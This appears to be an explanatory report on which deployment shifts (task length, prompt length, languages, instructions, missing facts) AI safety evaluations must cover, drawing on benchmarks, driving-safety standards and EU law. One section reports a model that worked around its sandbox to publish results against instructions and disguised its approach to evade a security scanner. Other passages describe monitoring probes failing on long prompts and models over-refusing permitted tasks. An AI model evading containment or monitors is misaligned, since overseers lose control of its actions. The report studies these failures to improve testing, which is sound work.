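# Which deployment distribution shifts safety evaluations must cover

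## What is a deployment shift, and why can no evaluation cover every one?

A safety evaluation is a test used to judge whether an AI system will cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines evaluations broadly, as systematic assessments of a system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts, before or after deployment. Deployment means putting the system into operational use. Every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before deploying a new model, as Kaur observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), and regulators have begun to treat the results as their main empirical basis for oversight.

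Evaluators observe a system under test conditions and draw conclusions about how it will behave in deployment. A deployment shift is any difference between test and deployment conditions, including one that arises after release.

A hypothetical software company wants a coding agent to work on its code. An AI agent is a system that uses tools and acts in its environment with little or no human oversight. This one takes a written job, such as fixing the wrong date on an invoice, then reads the code, edits it, runs the company's checks and submits the change. Before the launch, an evaluation team gives the agent 500 jobs on a sealed copy of the code and finds none in which it does something harmful, such as deleting data that nobody asked it to touch or working around an access restriction.

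The test distribution is the mix of jobs and conditions in those 500 runs, and the deployment distribution is the mix the agent meets once 300 employees use it. Both terms cover which situations can come up and how often each one does. The harm rate is the share of uses in which the system does the harmful thing, under stated conditions and a stated scoring rule. Kaur stresses that this rate depends on the model and also on how the evaluators provoke the behaviour, how they score it, which attackers they have in mind and how they draw the sample. A change in any of these changes the rate, even if the model stays the same.

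### The three classical kinds of shift

Machine-learning researchers worked on this problem long before there were agents, mostly for classifiers, which are programs that take an input x and predict a label y. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) clarified the field's confused vocabulary. It defines dataset shift as any case in which the joint distribution of x and y differs between the training data and the "test" data. Here "test" means the environment in which the classifier will work, which AI evaluators call deployment. The joint distribution splits into two factors, and each kind of shift is a change in one factor while the other stays the same.

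In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relation between input and outcome, P(y|x), stays the same. For example, suppose a bank's customers start to travel more. Foreign purchases become common, though any given pattern of spending is just as suspicious as before. The bank's fraud detector now processes more inputs that were rare in its training data.

Prior probability shift, or label shift, is a change in how common each outcome is, P(y), while P(x|y) stays the same. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of diagnosis during a pandemic. The disease causes the same symptoms as before, but many more patients have it, so the same cough is now stronger evidence of it.

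Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and their correct labels. In the same survey's radiology example, doctors after 2020 might label a patchy pattern on a chest X-ray COVID-19 pneumonia, when they would once have labelled the same pattern bacterial pneumonia. Moreno-Torres and colleagues rank concept shift as the hardest of the kinds that researchers had tackled. They mostly set aside cases in which both factors change together, which they considered rarer and, at the time of writing, "impossible to solve".

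That last point is a problem for anyone who evaluates agents, because moving from a sealed test to daily use tends to change both the agent's tasks and the consequences of a given action.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues also name a changing environment and sample selection bias as two common causes of shift. Sample selection bias is a systematic flaw in how people collect data, and the coding agent's evaluation team almost certainly introduced it. Short, tidy jobs are easy to set up and score, so the 500 jobs contain a lot of them.

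### What else changes for an agent

The classical scheme assumes a program that gives one answer to one input, but an agent takes many actions in a setting that other people keep changing. The differences for the company's agent might look like this.

| What can change | In the test | Some months into use |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Four evaluators | 300 employees, some of whom cannot read code |
| Language | English | English, Portuguese and Polish |
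| Instructions | One standard prompt | Extra standing instructions from each team |
| Affordances (what the agent is able to do in its setting) | Edit a sealed copy | Reach the network, install packages, use live credentials |
| Horizon (how long it works without human intervention) | Under two hours | Overnight, for some jobs |
| Other agents | None | A second agent reviews the changes |
| Safeguards | A person approves each command | Many users switch approval off |
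| The model | The tested version | The supplier's next version |
| Time | This spring's software and attackers | Next winter's |

Some of these have changed quickly in real products. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports usage data for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The median turn, measured from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat in weeks when the user base doubled. New users let the agent run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions behind them. The experienced users also interrupted more often (about 9% of turns against 5%), so they were still supervising the agent, but in a different way. These data cover one product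 from one company and end in early 2026. Still, a test modelled on a typical new user's typical session would have missed most of these changes.

Language matters because models perform worse in unfamiliar languages and cultural contexts, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes. Other shifts come from the systems around the model. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists outside tools whose interfaces change, stored memories that are out of date, and contexts longer than any in training. It adds that an agent's own actions change its environment, which is mostly not true of classifiers. For example, a coding agent that rewrites the build scripts later works on a codebase it has partly written. Agents that look safe when evaluators test them separately may also produce an unsafe result together. Because suppliers and customers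 keep updating models, prompts and tool policies, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends treating safety measurements as quantities that change over time.

A change of this sort can go unnoticed when the headline score is stable. *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?* (2026) tested a fixed set of written instructions, distilled from one model's runs with a context of 32,000 tokens (word fragments), at contexts of 128,000 tokens. First-attempt accuracy held steady or rose by up to six percentage points. But in an audit of 150 pairs of runs with one model at the longer setting, the share that repeated an identical search rose from 17.3% to 39.3%. The researchers call the test exploratory, and a repeated search is wasteful but hardly dangerous. Still, a team that tracked only first-attempt accuracy would have missed the increase.

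### Why a clean test needs a linking assumption

To apply the result of the 500 clean runs to the company's daily work, someone has to give a reason why a result under test conditions should hold in deployment. That reason is the linking assumption. Kaur sets three requirements for the inference: enough trials, test inputs that represent the deployment distribution, and good behaviour that extends beyond the particular prompts in the test. More runs satisfy the first requirement, and the linking assumption is that the other two hold.

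If a team sees no harm under its test distribution, Q, it still can't put an upper limit on the harm rate under the deployment distribution, P, unless it assumes something about how P and Q are related. The agent might do harm only in some set of situations, A. However many runs the team makes, A can be so rare under Q that every run is harmless, and so common under P that nearly every real use ends in harm. The team's data would look the same whether or not such a set exists.

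The effect doesn't require an extreme A. Suppose the company's agent does harm in 20% of jobs longer than eight hours and never in shorter ones. The test contains no long jobs, but they make up 5% of jobs in deployment.

- Harm rate in the test: 100% × 0 + 0% × 0.20 = 0%
- Harm rate in deployment: 95% × 0 + 5% × 0.20 = 1%

At 2,000 jobs a month, that is 20 harmful jobs. If the team ran another 50,000 short jobs, it would measure zero again, because a larger sample only makes the estimate more precise for the distribution it came from. If employees come to trust the agent and long jobs grow to 25% of the total, the rate of harmful jobs in deployment rises to 5%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

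A linking assumption lets the team put a useful bound on the deployment harm rate. If the team knows from job records that at most 5% of jobs will run past eight hours, and assumes that the agent does no harm in shorter jobs, as in the test, then the harm rate cannot exceed 5%, even if every long job goes wrong. The bound depends on both premises, so the team can no longer rely on it if live credentials change how the agent behaves in short jobs.

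*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), which concerns agents that revise the software around them, defines a measure of the gap between evaluation and deployment. Let J_dep(A) be the expected score of agent A on deployment tasks and J_prod(A) its expected score on the tasks that the evaluation represents. The discrepancy is the largest value of |J_dep(A) − J_prod(A)| over the current agent and every successor that might replace it. If the score measures the rate of harm and the discrepancy is at most 0.02, then the harm rate in deployment is within two percentage points of the rate on the tasks that the evaluation represents. Test scores alone cannot establish that bound. The theory also separates this gap from drift, the change in tasks from one step to the next. This is sensible because an evaluation can be accurate when it is run and become outdated within months.

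Recording every job request would help the company estimate the share of long jobs, but it would not determine the harm rate. Tasche (2023) treats the statistical version of this problem, in which a researcher sees all the new inputs and wants to know how common each outcome is among them. Many joint distributions of inputs and outcomes fit the same observed inputs, so the problem has no definite answer until the researcher restricts the candidates. Researchers usually do this by making a linking assumption, either covariate shift or prior probability shift.

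There is some evidence that the link is weak in practice. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. By Kaur's similarity scores, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But the real queries came from ordinary use, and Kaur notes that actual attack traffic might be much more similar to the test prompts. There seems to be no large public sample of attack traffic to check this.

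A safety claim should therefore state the conditions under which it was tested. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about self-driving cars. It discusses a study that compared crashes over 7.14 million miles of driverless Waymo trips with a benchmark for human drivers. Even with that many miles, the comparison depends on geography, road type and operating conditions, and extending it beyond them takes further evidence. For the coding agent, the team can defend the claim "no harmful actions in 500 jobs of under two hours, on a sealed copy, with a person approving each command", but not the broader claim "the agent is safe", which it has not tested.

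### Why nobody can test every combination

The company should test the long jobs too, but covering everything else in the table is much harder because the conditions multiply. If each of the nine rows has just three settings, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations. By Kaur's arithmetic, each combination needs roughly 300 jobs with no harm before a 1% harm rate becomes unlikely. That comes to 5.9 million jobs. If one of the three horizon settings is eight hours, those long jobs alone take about 1,800 years of running time. Computers can run them in parallel, but someone still has to pay for them and score them.

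Software testers partly solve this problem by covering every pair of settings rather than every combination. With nine factors of three settings each, 27 well-chosen combinations are enough to do this. This catches a failure that needs two conditions, such as a long job and live credentials, but can easily miss one that also needs approval switched off.

Three settings per row is an underestimate. Instructions can't be reduced to a fixed list of settings, and next winter's tools and model do not exist yet. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that evaluation conditions "will never perfectly match" those of actual use, and that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Evaluators therefore have to choose which shifts to test.

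### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about that choice often go wrong because "this shift matters" can mean that the shift could happen, that it would change the system's behaviour, or that the result would be bad. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) draw similar distinctions for much larger harms, and warn that evidence for one step in a pathway does not automatically support the others.

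If the company opens an office in Lisbon, the agent will almost certainly get jobs in Portuguese. These may change its behaviour a little, and the likely result is some clumsy code that a reviewer sends back.

An engineer in a hurry could easily give the agent credentials for a live database. The agent might then run the same careless clean-up command that it ran in the test, where the evaluators scored it as harmless because the database was a copy. In deployment, that command deletes customer records. A team that looks only for changes in behaviour will miss this shift.

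A researcher might also use a computer search to find a string of nonsense characters that makes the agent ignore its restrictions when placed in a code comment. The agent's behaviour changes dramatically, and the result could be serious, but the experiment does not test whether the string could ever get into the company's code. The string is a plausible shift if it has a credible route in, such as a public software package that the agent installs. If nobody knows of such a route, it is a remote perturbation, a change that someone can construct but that has no known credible route into this deployment.

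Each question also needs its own evidence. The team can use job records and the company's plans to judge whether a shift could happen. It usually has to run the agent under the new conditions to learn whether the shift would change the agent's behaviour. How bad the result would be depends largely on permissions, backups and how soon a person would notice, and the team can investigate much of that without running the agent.

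## Which shifts have changed the results of safety evaluations?

In July 2026, OpenAI described a model that had misbehaved in ways the company's existing evaluations missed. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods and allowed limited, monitored use of it internally. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they hit the limits of their sandbox (a closed environment that confines an agent's actions), but the new model often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way around the limits.

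In one case, OpenAI told the model to post the results of a research task only to an internal chat channel, but the model followed the task's own instructions, which asked for a submission to a public code repository. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted its work publicly. This was one of several cases in 2026 in which a test reached real systems. Earlier models had given up at the same point. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model's attempt to access other systems' private solutions, and the model changed its approach so the scanner would not recognise it. Controls that approve one action at a time are weak against this, because each step can look acceptable by itself.

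OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. A test that lasts a few minutes can't measure whether a model still follows the user's initial rules hours later. OpenAI trained the model to retain instructions and reports that it then behaved as intended for longer.

After the incidents, OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new adversarial evaluations, retrained the model, and added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed low in severity. It restored limited internal access and had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published the account.

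This is good evidence that a clean result on short tasks can fail to carry over to long ones, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect is. OpenAI published no failure rates from before or after, and was reporting on its own product. The model was also new, so task length was not the only change. To isolate one shift, researchers have to keep everything else the same, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 come close to that.

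### Tools and longer conversations

A chatbot's harmful output is text, while an agent can also change records, send money or delete files. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as agents in 1,072 simulated work scenarios. A second model plays a user who pressures the agent, and a judge model labels the whole run safe or unsafe. In one scenario, an agent handles a building permit, and the source records show that a fire-safety inspection is still outstanding. The agent opens the records, reports no discrepancy, and closes the permit when the user presses it to hurry.

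On average, 47.1% of runs were unsafe. The rate was below 10% for two Claude models and above 80% for Llama-3.3-70B. These rates are for agents only, and there is no chat version of the same scenarios to compare them with, so we can't tell from them how much the tools changed the rate. Jia and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Cartagena and Teixeira argue that safety in text does not transfer to tool calls. A matched comparison is also hard to design, because a plain chat has no permit for the model to close.

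The effect of the number of turns is easier to isolate. Jia and colleagues ran 180 of the scenarios on five models, once with a limit of four turns and once with ten. They kept the model, its instructions, the simulated user's set-up and the judging criteria the same. The share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3% to 49.4%, or 11 more runs out of 180. Six of the 11 came from scenarios about errors that build up over many steps, where the rate rose from 62.9% to 80.0%. The rate stayed at 62.9% in scenarios about objective drift, in which the agent gradually swaps its original goal for another, although the researchers had expected length to affect them.

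The effect is fairly small, and some of it may be chance, because the simulated user's messages vary between runs. In a separate check, human annotators agreed with the judge's labels in only 78.1% of comparisons. The researchers examined 170 unsafe runs in detail, and in 93 of them the first unsafe step came within the agent's first two turns. Long conversations led to some extra failures, but most failures in these scenarios didn't require a long conversation.

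### Longer prompts

A shift can also make a safeguard fail without any change to the model it monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studied probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations as it processes a prompt. Probes need far less computation than a second language model checking each request. The Google DeepMind team trained them mostly on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It then tested them on attacks embedded in large amounts of code, in prompts of up to about a million tokens.

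| Detector | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention probe, no long prompts in training | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| Attention probe, long prompts added to training | 9.40% | 1.34% |
| Redesigned probe, no long prompts in training | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to check the request | 8.58% | 6.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted to check the request | 11.37% | 55.41% |

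The standard probe takes a weighted average of scores across the whole prompt, so a short harmful request in a long prompt can have little effect on the result. The redesigned probe averages scores over a small moving window and uses the highest average. This worked nearly as well as training on long prompts, which made training 22 times as expensive.

The long attacks came from a different set of harmful requests, so length was not the only change. Length is still the most likely reason the standard probe did so much worse on them. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better on the long set than on the short one, so the requests themselves can't have been much harder to recognise.

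The standard probe raised no false alarms on harmless long prompts, so a team that checked only for false alarms would have given it a perfect score even though it had almost stopped working.

Kramár and colleagues also tested conversations that start innocently and become malicious over several turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.51% of these attacks. The standard probe missed 35.91%, even though its training data included multi-turn examples.

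### Instructions about authority

Operators decide how much freedom to give an agent in its instructions, and they can change the wording at any time. Jia and colleagues ran the same models through every scenario under two sets of instructions. One told the agent that it was "trusted to operate independently" within its normal scope. The other told it that actions outside normal operations were strictly prohibited and that it must pay attention to the risks of its actions.

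The warning lowered the unsafe rate for most models and most types of risk. The Claude models had little room to improve. The warning helped less in scenarios with misleading information, outside inducements or long tasks, perhaps because an agent that has accepted a false record doesn't detect that it is about to break a rule.

Neither set of instructions was neutral, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the trust. Still, if a test uses strict instructions and a customer later writes permissive ones, the test will probably make the deployment look safer than it is.

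### Missing information

An agent may intend to follow a rule and still break it because it lacks a fact. *EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 300 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same request and tools, but the action is prohibited in one and permitted in the other. For example, a user asks an agent to pay a supplier $42,800. The person who approved the payment may authorise up to $30,000 in the prohibited version and up to $50,000 in the permitted one. The researchers then hide the limit, and the agent can't recover it by reading the record again. Everything else the agent reads is still true.

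GPT-6-Luna took the prohibited action in 3.0% of tasks when it had all the facts, and at least once in 21.0% of tasks when Zhang and colleagues hid relevant facts. These two rates aren't comparable because each task had one run with all the facts and, for this model, about ten with facts missing. If hiding facts made no difference and each run failed independently 3% of the time, ten runs would still produce at least one failure in 1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26% of tasks. Real failures probably cluster in the same few tasks, which would make 26% too high a baseline, but extra runs alone can clearly create a large apparent effect.

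The average share of runs that failed is a fairer comparison. It rose from 3.0% to 7.9% for GPT-6-Luna and from 4.0% to 18.5% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. For GLM-4.7-Flash it barely changed, from 75.7% to 76.0%, because that model usually took the prohibited action even when it had the facts that ruled it out.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the smallest omission that causes a failure. They hid the relevant facts one at a time, then in larger combinations, until the agent took the prohibited action or they had tried every combination. If a task has c relevant facts and the smallest harmful omission removes m of them, its score is m/(c + 1). The payment task has two relevant facts, the amount and the limit, so the possible scores are:

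- 0 if the agent makes the prohibited payment with all the facts available
- 1/3 if it pays once one of the two is hidden
- 2/3 if it pays only when both are hidden
- 1 if it never pays

GPT-6-Luna averaged 84.8% on this scale, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 68.4% and Qwen3-14B 7.8%. With complete records, GPT-6-Luna failed in 9 of the 300 tasks and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 12, so an evaluation that used only complete records would have rated them about equally safe. Omissions caused failures in another 56 tasks for GPT-6-Luna and another 127 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

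An agent can also score high by being too cautious, since one that refuses everything scores 100%. GPT-6-Luna completed only 51.0% of the permitted tasks even when it had all the facts. The size of an omission also doesn't show how likely it is, since a missing spending limit could be routine at one company and nearly impossible at another.

The same benchmark includes a shift that made agents safer. Zhang and colleagues gave agents an extra tool that returned the hidden facts on request. Compared with hiding the same facts without offering the tool, this reduced the share of tasks with a prohibited action for all ten models. The drop was 45.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.7 for GLM-4.7-Flash, which hardly ever used the tool. Nine of the ten models also completed more of the permitted tasks. Adding a tool can therefore reduce harm, although in 2.0% of tasks DeepSeek-V4-Pro took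 a prohibited action with the tool but not without it.

### From a general assistant to a specific job

Companies often restrict a general model to one job, such as answering staff questions about holidays and pay. The restriction causes a concept shift, meaning that the correct response to the same question changes. A human-resources assistant told to refuse off-topic questions should refuse a chemistry question that a general assistant should answer. A test of the general assistant can't detect failures under the new rule because it scores an answer to the chemistry question as acceptable.

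In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) turned each model into 21 such assistants by giving it written policies. They first asked 3,351 off-topic exam questions plainly. They then asked them again after another model had reworded each one to resemble a request the assistant was supposed to handle, without changing the underlying question.

| Model | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised ones |
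|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.9% | 78.0% |

Disguising the questions had a very large effect on some models and almost none on Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4.1. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused far more of the disguised questions than the plain ones. Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant can't be trusted with a complicated policy if it can't keep to an obvious boundary. Their worry is reasonable, but the questions are harmless, and a model might answer off-topic chemistry questions while still refusing dangerous requests.

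Turning on reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before it answers, made one model refuse fewer off-topic questions and a similar model refuse more, so the effect on one could not be safely predicted from the effect on the other. Qwen-3 (32B)'s refusal rate for plain off-topic questions fell from 96.5% to 37.9%. For Qwen-3 (30B), which is almost the same size and from the same family, that rate rose from 81.9% to 99.5%, and its refusal rate for disguised questions rose from 24.0% to 93.1%.

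An earlier mistake in the conversation also changed the results. Lei and colleagues took the human-resources assistant, began with a disguised question that the model had previously answered, and then asked another one. Llama-3.3 (70B) refused 68.9% of disguised questions in fresh conversations, but 2.8% after the earlier mistake. Gemma-3 (27B)'s refusal rate on disguised questions fell from 74.2% to 23.3%, though it still refused nearly all the plain ones. These drops are much larger than the change Jia and colleagues measured when they raised the limit from four turns to ten. The two studies measure different behaviour, but together they suggest that evaluators should vary what happened earlier in a conversation as well as its length.

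### Other languages

The evidence on language is the most mixed. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of Llama-3.1-8B on the same harmful requests in English and five other languages. The model gave unsafe answers to none of the 75 English prompts and to 35 of the 375 prompts (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The comparison leaves out requests for song lyrics, because the model couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba and that failure would have counted as safe behaviour. Zero unsafe answers to only 75 English prompts is compatible with a true rate of about 4%, so the gap between English and the other languages could be smaller than it looks.

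*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) reports a much smaller difference across 14 models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average safety score fell by 0.03 from the English prompts to the full set in four languages, excluding GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which had perfect scores on both. Two other models were unchanged, and three scored slightly higher on the full set. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 to 0.53. English prompts make up a quarter of the full set, so the gap between English and the other three languages is about a third larger, roughly 0.04 on average and 0.16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The perfect scores may partly reflect prompts that are too easy for the newest models.

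Government AI institutes tested two older open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that results in every language stayed within about 10–15% of the English ones. Protection against jailbreaks (prompts that try to override a model's rules) was weakest, with only about half the responses acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one of the models. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in some of the other languages, by up to about 14%. Annotators found no significant difference between Cantonese and English in how often answers were unacceptable.

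Vij and colleagues also had people check an automatic judge's labels. The people and the judge disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, which is as large as the safety differences the institutes were trying to measure. The judge often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful content. Automatic scoring, which both the Llama test and AIR-BENCH Live relied on, could therefore hide a real gap between languages.

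In OffTopicEval, Qwen-3 (235B) clearly did better in Chinese and Hindi than in English. It refused 28.7% of disguised off-topic questions in English, 39.6% in Chinese and 61.6% in Hindi, and still accepted nearly all legitimate requests. Mistral (24B) also refused more of the disguised questions in Hindi than in English, but its acceptance of legitimate requests fell from 73.1% to 49.0%, so part of its apparent improvement came from refusing more requests of every kind. Translation may also have made the disguise less effective.

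### How far the effects can be compared

The table below shows the main effects and whether an evaluator could have named each shift before testing. The last column is a judgement, and hindsight makes it easier to answer yes.

| Shift | Effect | Could someone have named it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Short to very long tasks (OpenAI) | New failures; no published rates | Yes, from the model's purpose, but not the particular failures |
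| Chat to agent | No matched measurement | Yes, as soon as someone adds tools |
| 4 to 10 turns (Jia and colleagues) | Unsafe runs: 43.3% to 49.4% | Yes |
| One earlier mistake in the conversation (Lei and colleagues) | Refusals of disguised questions, Llama-3.3: 68.9% to 2.8% | Partly; the test needs a known failure to start from |
| Short to long prompts (Kramár and colleagues) | Missed attacks: 10.0% to 87.9% for one probe; 8.6% to 6.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, from the maximum prompt length |
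| Permissive to strict instructions (Jia and colleagues) | Fewer unsafe runs for most models | Yes, since the operator writes them |
| Complete to missing facts (Zhang and colleagues) | Prohibited actions: 3.0% to 7.9% for GPT-6-Luna; 75.7% to 76.0% for GLM-4.7-Flash | Yes in general, but not always which facts |
| Added tool for finding hidden facts (Zhang and colleagues) | Tasks with a prohibited action: down by 0.7 to 45.3 percentage points | Yes, since the developer adds it |
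| Plain to disguised off-topic questions (Lei and colleagues) | Refusals: 69.7% to 4.2% for Llama-3.3; 95.1% to 95.2% for Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes in general, but not every disguise |
| English to other languages | From a 9.3-point rise in unsafe answers to no change or an improvement | Yes, from the expected users |

Most of these shifts were broadly foreseeable, but their effects were much harder to predict because the same shift could ruin one model's results and leave another's unchanged.

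Readers can't use the table to rank the shifts by importance, because the studies used different models and measured outcomes that aren't equivalent, such as missed cyberattacks and answered chemistry questions. Selective reporting makes a ranking even less reliable. Researchers tend to build benchmarks around shifts they already expect to cause trouble, and a shift that has no effect is less likely to become a paper. OpenAI also chose which incidents to describe. Large effects are therefore probably more common among published shifts than among all the shifts a system will encounter, though nobody knows how many other shifts researchers tried and dropped.

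Selective reporting is less of a problem within a single study that publishes results for every model and condition, which is why the null results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the improvements in Hindi are available. These studies show that a shift can change a safety result, and some show that it doesn't always. To find out which shifts matter most for one system, evaluators would have to test it under all of them, including some they expect to make no difference, with the same measure of harm.

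## What makes a shift foreseeable enough to test?

Many of the shifts that have changed a safety result will never occur at a given company. To decide which to test, evaluators can start from the developer's declared use, meaning what the system is for, who will use it and under what conditions. They then test the shifts that are likely to come up in that use. Engineers and regulators have worked out this approach in most detail for self-driving cars.

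### Declaring where a system may operate

A carmaker declares an operational design domain for its automated driving system, which is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to operate and for which the carmaker offers safety evidence. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) quotes the industry definition, which covers limits on geography, environment and time of day, as well as features of the traffic or the road.

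If a driving system's domain is divided highways in dry weather, its developer needs to make sure that the system stops driving once heavy snow starts, but doesn't need to show that the car drives well in it.

### From a domain to a list of tests

In 2021, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules approved a regulation on automated lane keeping. Under it, an activated system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The regulation ties "preventable" to the simulated performance of a skilled and attentive human driver, but de Gelder and Op den Camp point out that it doesn't quantify either term.

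ISO 34502 (2022), from the International Organization for Standardization, is a guide to this kind of testing for limited-access highways. It defines a critical scenario as one with at least one risk factor, anything that makes harm more likely or more severe. The standard does not cover misuse or cybersecurity.

Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, explain how the standard builds its list. It groups risk factors by the part of driving that they disturb: perception (glare on a camera), traffic (a car that cuts in) or vehicle control (a strong wind). For traffic on highways it combines:

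- three types of road section: the main road, merge zones and exits
- two things the tested car can do: keep its lane or change lanes
- four things another car can do: cut in, cut out, come up too fast from behind, or drive too slowly in front

That makes 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 scenarios. Reimann and colleagues write that the full set of combined risk factors can count as the reasonably foreseeable critical scenarios. The highway list leaves out U-turns and driving backwards because it is based on the assumption that all vehicles behave reasonably. Drivers sometimes reverse on a highway after missing an exit, so the assumption excludes a scenario that is rare but easy to imagine.

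Each of the 24 is only a type of scenario, so someone still has to decide details such as how hard the car in front brakes. Japan's economy ministry, METI, funded the SAKURA project, whose results went into ISO 34502. DIVP's *ADS Safety Assurance Initiative in Japan* (2025) sets out the project's steps: measure real traffic, estimate how the details of each scenario vary, model a careful driver, and work out which collisions that driver would prevent. Under METI's (2023) plan for SAKURA's scenario database, users select a scenario, enter the conditions of their domain, such as speed, weather and road curvature, and set an encounter probability. The database then returns the range that counts as foreseeable, which depends partly on the probability the user set.

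De Gelder and Op den Camp show how much depends on this setting. They used 63 hours of driving by 20 people in one instrumented car, during which the car in front slowed down 1,300 times, or 20.6 times an hour. They then looked for a range of braking that satisfies:

encounters per hour × (1 − share of encounters inside the range) = threshold

With a threshold of 0.1 cases an hour, out of 20.6 an hour in total, the share outside the range is 0.1 / 20.6 = 0.49%. The range therefore has to include the other 99.51%, and any harder braking is not reasonably foreseeable. The limit was estimated in two ways, by fitting a smooth curve to all the data and by fitting a standard extreme-value curve to the hardest 10% of braking.

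| Threshold for cases outside the range | Hardest foreseeable braking, curve through all data | Hardest foreseeable braking, extreme-value curve |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10 hours | 3.01 m/s² | 2.34 m/s² |
| One in 100 hours | 5.41 m/s² | 3.36 m/s² |

At the first threshold, braking at 2.7 m/s² is foreseeable by one method and unforeseeable by the other, even though both use the same data. The methods aren't perfectly comparable, because the first also sets limits on speed. The second row is an extrapolation, since 63 hours of driving is too little to measure directly what happens once in 100 hours.

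A per-hour threshold also doesn't account for the size of the fleet. If a company's cars drive a million hours a year, a threshold of one in 100 hours leaves about 10,000 encounters a year outside the range.

De Gelder and Op den Camp decide whether a collision is preventable by simulating a skilled and attentive driver who takes 0.92 seconds on average to react and can brake at up to 6 m/s². If this driver would probably crash too, they classify the collision as not preventable.

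### Which scenarios to test first

A list of foreseeable scenarios can still be too long to test in full. ISO 34505 (2025) includes frequency, criticality and complexity among its criteria for evaluating test cases, and its final draft explains what each measures.

Frequency is how often a scenario happens in real driving. Criticality reflects the number and weight of the scenario's risk factors. One possible measure combines the expected time to a collision with the expected speed of impact. A slow queue on a highway in good weather scores low, while a much slower car that cuts in just ahead scores high. Complexity reflects how many things can vary at once, such as lanes, weather and other road users. A complex scenario takes more work to build and has more combinations to test, but it isn't necessarily dangerous.

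The draft also notes that some scenarios at the edge of the domain are more critical than those well inside it. An evaluator who samples only typical conditions will rarely test the edge.

The published standard has a clause on scenario priority and an annex on sorting tests by several criteria. It also includes a post-test check of how likely the tested scenarios are to occur in reality.

The draft lets evaluators estimate criticality without knowing anything about the particular driving system, which is reasonable when the danger comes mostly from speed and distance. This approach is harder to apply to AI agents because language models vary too much in how they react to the same shift, so evaluators need some evidence about the model itself.

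### Foreseeable misuse in European law

The European Union's AI Act covers misuse, which the ISO highway standard leaves out. Article 3 defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies, including its context and conditions. This includes uses specified in sales materials as well as in the manual, so a provider can't advertise a system for any use and then declare a narrow purpose in the instructions.

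Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Recital 65, an explanatory passage in the Act, adds risks from interaction between the system and its environment. The definition is partly circular because it explains foreseeable misuse by foreseeable behaviour. It also sets no threshold like the encounters per hour used in driving.

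The risk-management duties are in *Article 9* and apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which would probably not include a coding agent that corrects invoices. In the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, the provider has to:

- identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks when people use the system as intended
- estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse
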